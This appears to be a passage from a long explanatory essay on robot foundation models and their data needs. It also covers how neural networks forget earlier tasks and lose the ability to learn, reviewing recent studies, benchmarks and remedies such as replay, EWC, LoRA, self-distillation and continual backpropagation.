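Generalist, a company that trains robot models, disputes the data shortage. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a model trained on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recorded manipulation, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Goldberg restated his argument two months later in an interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026). By April 2026, Generalist had more than 500,000 hours, or about 57 years.

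Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours of recordings a week in November. At that pace it would take roughly 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of recordings, which is much better than Goldberg's figure but still far too slow to be useful. The company's case therefore depends on robots needing far less data than language models do.

Its main evidence is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data:

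L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement on some task, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the general training data, and D_c and α are constants Generalist fits to its measurements. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in data would lower the error by about 21%. The law held for all the tasks the company measured, provided the network was large enough. Models with one billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve. The company also found that the variety and quality of the recordings mattered more than their volume.

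Lower prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will succeed at a physical task such as folding a shirt. Generalist reports that success on real robots also rose with general training, in tests where evaluators did not know which model they were watching. But its best GEN-0 results, up to 99% success on some tasks, also used more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reports a large reduction in that requirement. Its general training uses no robot data. Instead, people wear inexpensive recording devices during ordinary activities, which captures the hand movements missing from YouTube and avoids the expense of teleoperation. The model then trains on about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and a network that had no general training.

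| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. In one run, it packed blocks more than 1,800 times without anyone stepping in. A robot with a 99% success rate would have almost no chance of succeeding 1,800 times in a row, so either GEN-1 is much more reliable than that at packing blocks, or it dropped some and picked them up again, which would also be useful.

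The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence for general training than the rise from 64% to 99%, because the first two columns compare the same kind of model with and without that training. GEN-1 differs from GEN-0 in many ways, including reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods of running the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise to 99% came from more data. Generalist chose the three tasks, each of which repeats one job at a fixed station. The company acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

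Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute tested the value of general training more carefully in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They used blind, randomized trials on real and simulated robots to compare policies pretrained on many tasks with specialists trained from scratch on one. After fine-tuning, the pretrained policies were generally more successful and coped better with changed conditions, and they could learn a new task from less data. This supports the direction of Generalist's claim, but it does not show that a pretrained policy can skip fine-tuning.

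Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes placing a single demonstration of a task in GEN-1.5's context window, which holds 30 seconds of experience. The model then attempts the task with no change to its weights. The demonstration can come from the robot itself or from a person using a pair of handheld grippers. According to IoT Tech News, the company had not designed the model to learn this way.

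eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* gives the success rate as 59% on average across ten simple tasks. Ten updates to the weights, using five minutes of data, raised it to 83%. These are impressive numbers for so little teaching, and too low for most paid work. The demonstrations last between three and twelve seconds, which is long enough to show a robot how to open a jar but not how to make lunch.

### Training on failures and slow attempts

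Generalist relies on the quantity of human recordings, while Physical Intelligence has concentrated on making good use of recordings of mixed quality. If the training data includes failed and clumsy attempts, the policy may learn to imitate a blend of good and bad technique.

Ai and colleagues deal with this by labelling the recordings. For each recording, the prompt can include how long the attempt took, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the moments when the robot made a mistake. The model learns what both clumsy and good attempts at peeling a carrot look like. When using the model, the developers request quality 5, a fast time and no mistakes. During training, they leave out parts of the prompt at random so that the model also works when some are missing.

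The researchers tested the labels on laundry by training eight models, four with the labels and four without. Within each group, the training data ranged from the best 30% of the recordings to all of them. Adding the worse recordings could lower performance without labels, but performance kept rising when the labels were used. This matters for the data gap because robots produce many failures, most of which developers had been throwing away.

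The labels also let one general model learn the specialists' skills. Physical Intelligence included recordings of the π\*0.6 robots in the training data for π0.7, which then matched their success at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry without fine-tuning for those tasks. It was also faster at the boxes and laundry. All three tasks were in its training data, however, so the comparison does not show whether its skills transfer to new tasks.

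### New objects and new places

An unfamiliar object is often the easiest kind of novelty for a robot, because the vision-language network may recognize it from its training on web data and the movement may be almost the same as one the robot has already learned. π0.7 wiped a pair of headphones and spun a desk fan, although nobody had collected recordings of either. Ashwin Balakrishna, who works on the model, told TechCrunch that he bought a set of gears at random and asked the robot to turn one, and "it just worked". None of these objects needs much care with force, so an unfamiliar wine glass would be a harder test.

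A robot in an unfamiliar room faces a different background, different lighting and a different arrangement of objects. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, where the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying items away or wiping up a spill. They report a high success rate, well above those of the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6.

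Variety in the training data seems to make such transfer possible. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse at short tasks it had not practised. Removing a random 20% hurt performance far less. Because both models were trained on the same amount of data, the comparison is unusually good evidence that adding more recordings of the same task is not enough.

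### A new robot

Skills are harder to transfer to a different robot body (a different "embodiment") because the old movements may no longer work. Physical Intelligence collected its laundry recordings mostly on a pair of light arms. It then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with two UR5e arms, which are longer, heavier industrial machines, without giving the model any recordings of folding on them.

The UR5e succeeded in 80% of its attempts, using a different technique from the one operators had used with the small robot. They had tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while the UR5e came down on the shirt vertically, which suits its longer arms better.

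For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the UR5e through the same task. They had folded shirts with the small robot but never with the UR5e, and they got no practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time over thirty attempts. With so few attempts, the true human rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. An operator would probably improve after a morning on the new arms, while the robot would need further training to improve.

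The training data included the UR5e doing other jobs, so only the combination of this robot and this task was new. Both robots also have two arms with simple grippers, so the result doesn't show that a skill would transfer to a five-fingered hand.

### The air fryer

New tasks are the hardest case, and the argument over them has centred on one test, in which Physical Intelligence instructed a robot running its π0.7 model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had deliberately collected no recordings of this task. With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, beginning with picking up the sweet potato and opening the air fryer.

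The company then used these spoken instructions to train a second policy that observes the scene and generates the next instruction. Using this policy's instructions, the robot did roughly as well as it had with a human coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it through the task.

The robot's success rate with the air fryer is widely reported to have risen from 5% to 95%. Those numbers come from Lucy Shi, another of the model's developers, who told TechCrunch about an early experiment in which she and her colleagues spent half an hour improving how they explained the task. Exame (2026) presents them as the difference between no instructions and human guidance, which is not what Shi described. An informal recollection of one experiment is weak evidence for either percentage. If the percentages are even roughly right, though, the robot could already make the necessary movements and was failing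 because of how the task was explained.

Physical Intelligence's web announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the company searched the training data at length for the source of those movements. The company found two recordings of a robot pushing an air fryer closed, along with material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It considers these quite different from what its robot did and concludes that the model combined skills from several sources.

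The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID video, a robot arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. Doing the same with a sweet potato would require little that is new.

Ai and colleagues concede that they have so much data that they cannot say for certain which tasks are new. But they argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that users will not care where the pieces came from.

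The reply is right that a user with a sweet potato has no reason to care, but a user whose appliance appears nowhere in the data does, because a model that needs a close example for each task will not be useful for tasks outside its dataset. The objection does not show that π0.7 merely replayed the video, since the robot in the video had a different body and held a different object. Retraining the model without the air-fryer recordings would come close to settling the question, but it would be expensive, and nobody has reported doing it.

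Even by the company's own account, robots are still much less reliable at unfamiliar tasks. They often succeed more than 90% of the time at familiar tasks, but 60–80% of the time at new tasks and new pairings of task and robot. At a 70% success rate, a robot given three unfamiliar tasks in a row will complete all three about a third of the time.

### High scores without understanding

A robot can also score well on a test while ignoring its instructions. Suppose every recording of a kitchen shows someone moving food from the fridge to the microwave. The network can predict the movements perfectly from the picture alone, so it never has to learn to use the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested for this by asking for food to be moved from the microwave to the fridge instead. Earlier models tended to fail such requests. π0.7 did much better, but on this task it needed the generated pictures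 of what each step should achieve.

Standard tests such as LIBERO, a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks, often miss the problem because they resemble the training data too closely. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes LIBERO's objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and finds that models scoring above 90% on the original tasks break down on the altered ones. It attributes the high scores largely to memorized links between scenes and movements.

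The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so π0.7 and GEN-1 may not share their failures. Still, those failures mean that a score above 90% on an unaltered benchmark is poor evidence of transfer for any model. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer test, compares each policy's performance under altered conditions with its performance under normal ones. This distinguishes a fragile policy, which might drop from 95% to 60%, from a weak one that scored 62% under normal conditions.

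Letian Fu's doctoral dissertation, written under Goldberg, describes many robot learning systems as still needing a lot of data and being prone to fail when the objects, scene, robot or instructions change. Physical Intelligence's customers have to work around these limitations. The company opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how partners adapt them to a job. The partners collect demonstrations, fine-tune the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, which makes robot arms, took four days to get its robot to smooth the edges of small spacers this way. That is quick, but developers may have to collect more demonstrations when the robot encounters something new, such as an inside-out garment or a misplaced part.

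## Why networks forget what they learned before

Training a robot model on new demonstrations can damage what it could already do. Language models have the same problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after a model trains on later ones. A network can lose most of an old ability in a short burst of training on a new one, whereas a person who takes up Spanish may get rusty at French over several years.

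### How learning one task damages another

A network with two weights can show the mechanism. Given an input (x₁, x₂), it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 5 when the input is (2, 1). Suppose training on A produces the weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, which are correct because 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

Task B is to output 1 when the input is (1, 2). The network outputs 4, which is 3 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, each training step subtracts η × error × input from the weights. With η = 0.1, the first step lowers w₁ by 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3 and w₂ by 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6.

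| Steps on task B | w₁ | w₂ | Output on B (target 1) | Output on A (target 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.475 | −0.05 | 1.375 | 2.9 |
| Many | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1 | 2.6 |

The network ends up perfect at B, but its error on A has risen from 0 to 2.4. The update for B contains no term for A, so the rising error on A does not slow the training.

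The network could have solved both tasks, since the weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 give exactly 5 on A and 1 on B. Training on B alone led to the nearest weights that solve B, and those don't solve A.

The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and each step changes the output on A by −η × (error on B) × 4. For the first step this is −1.2, which takes the output from 5 to 3.8. If the input for A had been (2, −1), the overlap would have been 0 and learning B would not have changed the output on A. But overlap also lets a network use what it learned on one task for another, so removing all overlap between tasks would prevent this transfer as well as the forgetting.

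### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, researchers usually train a model on T tasks in order and test it on all the earlier tasks after each one. If M(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the model has learned task i, the two standard measures are

average accuracy = [M(T, 1) + … + M(T, T)] / T

backward transfer = the average of M(T, j) − M(j, j) over all tasks before the last

Suppose a model scores 90% on each of three tasks just after learning it, but ends with 50% on the first, 70% on the second and 90% on the third. Its average accuracy is 70% and its backward transfer is (−40 − 20) / 2 = −30 points. A positive number would mean that training on later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones. Backward transfer can be misleading without average accuracy, because a model that learned very little has little to forget and so can score close to zero.

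Both measures can miss forgetting within a task. A model that forgets ten capital cities and learns ten others gets the same score on a geography test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and separately counts those it answered wrongly before and correctly afterwards. It also subtracts the changes that lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would produce.

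### Fading, hidden knowledge and temporary drift

Some earlier learning fades slowly, which differs from catastrophic forgetting because it doesn't require a conflicting task. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) links this to the gradual forgetting of examples from early in training. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, an early update keeps about 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps.

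A model may also retain knowledge that it can no longer produce. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on facts about two groups of invented people, such as their hometowns and employers. Each group's answers came from a different half of a list. They then trained the network on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, and then began to decline slowly. The first group never reappeared in training, so the knowledge behind the recovery must have survived the collapse.

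Their explanation resembles the two-weight example. All the facts share some structure, so learning the new ones shifts the network's internal signals for every fact in the same direction, towards the second half of the list. The network also rescales each signal to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling them too. Training then reverses the shift, and the network can recall the old facts again.

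Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights. The model recovered its old facts when the new facts were random, but not when they were about real products whose names hinted at the manufacturer. Even in the second case, removing a single direction of change from each block of weights restored most of the old facts. The researchers use "catastrophic" only for the slow, lasting loss, whereas most of the field uses it for any sharp loss. The distinction matters mainly for repairs, because a different prompt or a few old examples can sometimes bring back hidden knowledge, but a model has to relearn erased knowledge.

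Finally, a drop in accuracy may disappear if training continues. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) describes training language models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds but returned to its original level by the end of training. A researcher who tested the model only at round 300 would have reported substantial forgetting.

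### A problem from 1989

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network sums involving the number one and then sums involving the number two, after which it could no longer do the first set. This is an example of the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network has to be stable enough to retain old knowledge and plastic enough to acquire new knowledge, but improving one tends to worsen the other.

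People can learn new things while retaining old ones, and an influential explanation is that the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly, and the cortex slowly integrates them with existing knowledge. A team at the University of Alberta copied this arrangement in FAME, a reinforcement learning method described in *强化学习大本营新作*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. A fast learner learns each new task, and a slow learner merges the result into a long-term policy. Before each task, a statistical test determines whether the fast learner should start from the long-term policy, the policy for the previous task or scratch. FAME forgot less than several older methods on Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

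The brain may have other protections. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) describes a simulation in which inhibiting particular branches of a neuron let overlapping memories form without erasing each other. Nobody has yet confirmed this in living brains.

### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing examples of old tasks into the training for new ones. In the two-weight example, training on A and B together would lead to the weights 3 and −1, which solve both. The training loss becomes

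L = L_new + λ × L_replay

where λ sets how much the old examples count.

Replay normally requires the old data, which may be enormous, secret or lost. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model can often generate a substitute, because it learned to produce text like its training data. The researchers trained a tiny model to add, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and then to do a different kind of addition. Without replay, the model lost each skill as it learned the next. When it generated practice examples of the old tasks before learning each new one, it kept all its earlier skills.

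They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small public model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on science and general knowledge. They almost eliminated this loss with a form of replay that used text the model had generated itself and penalized changes in the probabilities it gave to each next word. The original training data was not public, and when they simply trained the model on similar data from another source, it forgot more than it did with no replay.

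Replay also can't increase a model's storage capacity. According to Marek and colleagues, a language model can hold roughly 2–4 bits per weight, so a model with six million weights holds at most 1.5–3 megabytes. They trained a model of this size on so much text that it was nearly full, and it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same design with much less training could hold both languages. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text so that their commercial products are cheap to run, and those models may be especially prone to this problem.

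### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, does without old data during later training. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017. After the old task, a program estimates how important each weight was to it, and later training then penalizes changes to the important ones:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

L_B is the loss on the new task. Weight i's value after the old task is wᵢ\*, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from it. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures its importance and is large if a small change in the weight would greatly affect the network's outputs on the old task. The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much protecting the old task counts relative to learning the new one.

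In the two-weight example, the output on A is twice as sensitive to w₁ as to w₂. Fisher information squares the sensitivity, so F₁ = 4 and F₂ = 1. The weights that solve B with the smallest penalty are about w₁ = 1.82 and w₂ = −0.41. They give an output of 3.2 on A instead of 2.6, which is closer to 5 but still wrong. EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 2 would solve B without changing the output on A.

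Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance, so a model with ten billion weights needs twenty billion extra numbers. The original version also adds a separate penalty on weight changes for each task, though later versions combine these into one. Strengthening the penalty protects more of what the network learned before but makes new tasks harder to learn.

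### Adding new weights

Another approach is to leave the old weights alone and train new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this cheaply. A network stores its weights in large tables called matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + UV

Training leaves W₀ fixed and adjusts only U and V, which are long and thin. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many as W₀.

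A developer who deletes U and V gets the original model back exactly. Giving every task its own pair therefore prevents new tasks from overwriting old ones. But something has to choose the right pair for each request, storage grows with the number of tasks, and what the model learns for one task doesn't help it with the others. A single shared pair avoids these problems, but each new task can overwrite the previous ones inside it.

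LoRA also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities while the added weights are in use. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

### RL's Razor

Recent work suggests that forgetting depends more on how far training moves the model's outputs than on how far it moves the weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else has written. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on those benchmarks barely changed as the new skill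 improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, especially when the new task was mathematics.

To explain the difference, they measured how much each model's answers on the new task had changed, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln[p₀(y) / p(y)]

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, p(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. If training changes this to 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.03, but if it changes to 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.36, even though the model is still always right.

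Reinforcement learning tends to cause small changes of this kind because the model trains on answers it generated itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from another source, which may be very different from its own. Shenfeld and colleagues call the preference for solutions close to the original model RL's Razor. They also tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the reduced forgetting, by removing those answers from the reinforcement learning. The model still forgot little, so the benefit seems to come from training on its own answers.

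In a small test with images of digits, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%, which casts doubt on the idea behind EWC. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the digit network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the divergence is more than a side effect of the training method. In the language models, the divergence accounted for only 71% of the variation. The researchers don't know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

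### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many tasks come only with examples of good work. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) developed a way for a model to learn from such examples while still practising on its own answers. They use the model as both student and teacher. The student sees only a question and writes an answer. The teacher also has an expert's answer to that question in its context window. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Because the teacher is nearly the same model as the student, its answers are usually closer than the expert's to what the student would have written.

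They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 65.5% on six older benchmarks before any further training.

| New task | Before training | Supervised: new task | Supervised: old benchmarks | Self-distillation: new task | Self-distillation: old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
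| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation barely lowered the average scores on earlier tasks, but one of the six scores, for following instructions, dropped from 74.3% to 66.8% after the chemistry training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that score much further, to 35.3%.

One model also learned all three tasks in sequence and kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as the next task began. But three tasks is a short sequence. The method also needs about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as much time as supervised fine-tuning, and it relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context window. On the chemistry task, a version of the model with three billion weights did worse with this method than with supervised fine-tuning, while one with fourteen billion did seven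 points better.

### Evolution strategies and anchored weight decay

Evolution strategies are another way to train a model from rewards. A program makes many copies of the model, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, scores the copies on the task, and moves the original's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. This is simpler to run than ordinary reinforcement learning. But in January 2026, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reported that the method steadily damaged the model's older skills, and that the weights moved 1,000 times as far as they did under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

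Cognizant, an IT company that develops evolution strategies, replied in June. It attributes the forgetting to random changes in weights that hardly affect the new task. Because these changes hardly affect the scores, training doesn't reverse them, and they accumulate. Using more copies averages out more of the randomness. Accuracy on older tasks fell by about 5 points with 30 copies and hardly fell with 256, but using 256 copies takes over eight times as much computation.

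The company's cheaper remedy is anchored weight decay. After each update, every weight w moves a small fraction γ of the way back towards its original value w₀:

new w = w − γ(w − w₀)

This is close to EWC with the same importance for every weight. Cognizant reports that in its own tests, on models with up to seven billion weights, it reduced the 5-point loss to almost nothing with only 30 copies, added 1–2% to the running time and did not hurt performance on the new task. Anchoring may work less well over many tasks, because a fixed anchor pulls the model away from everything it has learned since the start.

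Cognizant's measurements support RL's Razor in one respect and conflict with it in another. Even with anchoring, evolution strategies moved the weights further than GRPO did, yet the model forgot about as little, so the distance the weights move is again a poor predictor of forgetting. But GRPO changed the model's answers on the new task far more than evolution strategies did, and still caused less forgetting on average than evolution strategies with few copies, where RL's Razor would predict more. Cognizant found that changes in the model's answers on the old tasks predicted forgetting better, but a developer can measure those changes only if they know which old tasks to test.

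### Larger models and a hundred tasks

Most of these experiments involve small models and a few tasks. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) studied models with up to 12 billion weights. It traced much of the forgetting to the weights that score possible next words, specifically those for words that are rare in the new data. A one-line change to the training program prevented 39–68% of the forgetting without hurting new learning. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%. The facts in OLMo 2 were much easier to restore afterwards, so forgetting probably has more than one cause.

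Long sequences are much harder. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, without keeping any earlier examples. The model learned each set almost perfectly. After the hundredth set, it could correctly answer 1.2% of all the questions with ordinary fine-tuning, and 8.1% with the best single method for reducing forgetting.

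Combining remedies raised this to 34.9%. The best overall combination used self-generated replay, a penalty similar to EWC, self-distillation and a form of LoRA that merges each new pair of matrices into the main weights before starting another. On average, replay added 10–19 percentage points, depending on the data, and merging added 6–21, while the EWC-like penalty added at most 6. Replay and merging worked much better together than their separate effects would suggest.

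Even the best all-round combination only delayed the loss. Accuracy on a set fell by half after one or two more sets with ordinary fine-tuning, and after 19 to 32 more with the combination. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge also fell substantially. The test is severe because much of the material was arbitrary and the researchers allowed no stored examples, but a system that learns at work every day would face far more than 100 updates.

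### Do companies already avoid the problem?

One objection is that catastrophic forgetting may be a problem only for academics who leave old data out of training. AI companies fine-tune their models repeatedly and can mix old data into each new round, and the models keep getting better.

The best evidence for this view comes from Harmon and colleagues, who examined almost 30 combinations of models and further training chosen to reflect common practice. They tested each model on 12 public benchmarks before and after the training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what many laboratory studies had suggested, and larger models usually forgot less. Training in reasoning often improved performance in mathematics and logic considerably. Knowledge of culture declined more than knowledge of most other subjects. The study doesn't show that mixing in old data kept forgetting low, but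 the replay experiments make this plausible.

The objection is right about a company that updates its own model a few times a year, because the company has the old data, can afford to train on it again and can test the result before release. Learning continuously on the job is very different. Suppose a model learns 1,000 new examples every day for a year, and each day also rehearses 1,000 examples from every earlier day. By the end of the year it will have trained on 365,000 new examples and about 66 million rehearsed ones. The developer could fix the daily amount of rehearsal instead, but each earlier day would then get a shrinking share.

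Ke Sun, one of FAME's developers, similarly accepts in an interview with Leiphone that larger models and periodic retraining can reduce forgetting, but he doubts that the whole process of collecting data and training can be repeated indefinitely. His objection is about cost, so cheaper computing would weaken it. Mixing in old data also protects only what the developer thought to include, so a model may lose a rare fact or an unusual skill without anyone noticing. Marek and colleagues cite earlier findings that too much replay limits a model's plasticity, its capacity to learn new tasks.

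## Why networks lose the ability to learn new things

A network that trains on a long series of tasks can also become worse at learning, which lowers the scores it can reach on new tasks. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, as distinct from forgetting, which lowers the network's scores on old tasks.

Losing the ability to learn is different from forgetting. Suppose a network has learned 2,000 tasks one after another and can no longer do any of the earlier ones. In experiments, such a network often learns the next task worse than a new network does. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, since neither network knows anything useful. The old network starts with the weights left by its earlier training, which can be a poorer starting point than the small random numbers in a new network.

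### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Around 2000, psychologists described networks losing the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found the effect in programs that cycled through a series of Atari games. In the founding large study, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested many kinds of network over thousands of tasks.

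The experiment trained a network to distinguish between pairs of classes, one pair after another, drawn from the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. Later pairs were no harder than early ones, so a lasting fall in accuracy had to come from the network.

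The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network or worse. A linear network has no hidden layers and only adds up weighted pixel values, so the deep networks had lost almost all the benefit of being deep. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

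Another experiment ruled out forgetting as the explanation. A network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on all the old kinds. Up to 40 kinds, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so its earlier learning helped. After that it fell behind, and at 100 kinds its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so it had to adapt its walk. It did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for only about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. Experiments of this kind typically stop at 3 million steps, which would hide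 the collapse. They attribute the failure both to the robot forgetting how to walk well and to it losing the ability to relearn.

### What changes inside the network

The cause must be in the weights, because only they differ between the first task and the 2,000th. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the decline in the network's ability to learn.

Many units stop responding. A unit is a small part of the network that adds up its weighted inputs. In many networks, it passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero:

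h = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

If the weighted sum of a unit's inputs is negative for every example, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss, so the slope ∂L/∂w is zero. Training then doesn't change those weights, and the unit stays off. In a test with scrambled images of digits, up to 25% of the units were off for every example after 800 tasks.

The weights also grow, which can make the loss very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress in the flat ones, so learning slows.

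Finally, the units become more alike. The researchers measure this with the effective rank of a layer:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the relative strength of the k-th independent pattern in the units' outputs. Three equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 3. If one pattern has 98% of the strength and the other two have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.1, and the layer does little more than a single unit could.

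These are correlations, and they don't explain every case. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures. *AltNet* (December 2025) still described the precise cause as unknown. Prakash, He and colleagues propose a newer explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They find that before a network fails at a new task, the loss has already become flat in most of the directions that matter, so training has almost no slope to follow. Dead and duplicate units could both contribute to this flattening.

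### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the gradients used to train a neural network. To counter the loss of learning ability, Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which also regularly replaces a few units that contribute little.

After each ordinary update, the program scores every hidden unit:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

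|h| is the size of the unit's output, and Σ|w_out| is the total size of the weights that connect it to the next layer. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights totalling 1.5 contributes 3. One with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights totalling 0.5 contributes 0.05, and the next layer would hardly miss it.

The program then resets a tiny share of the units, starting with those that have the lowest scores. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the share was 0.00001 per update, so a layer of 512 units had one unit reset roughly every 200 updates.

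A reset gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. Its score also starts at zero, which would make it the next candidate for a reset, so the program exempts each new unit from resets for a set number of updates (1,000 in this experiment). Training continues throughout, and the network gradually starts to use the unit.

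Continual backpropagation did better than every other method on the ImageNet pairs and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-object experiment. On the 5,000th ImageNet pair, a new network needed about 125 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy. A network trained on the earlier pairs with continual backpropagation needed ten, evidently because it had kept something useful from those tasks.

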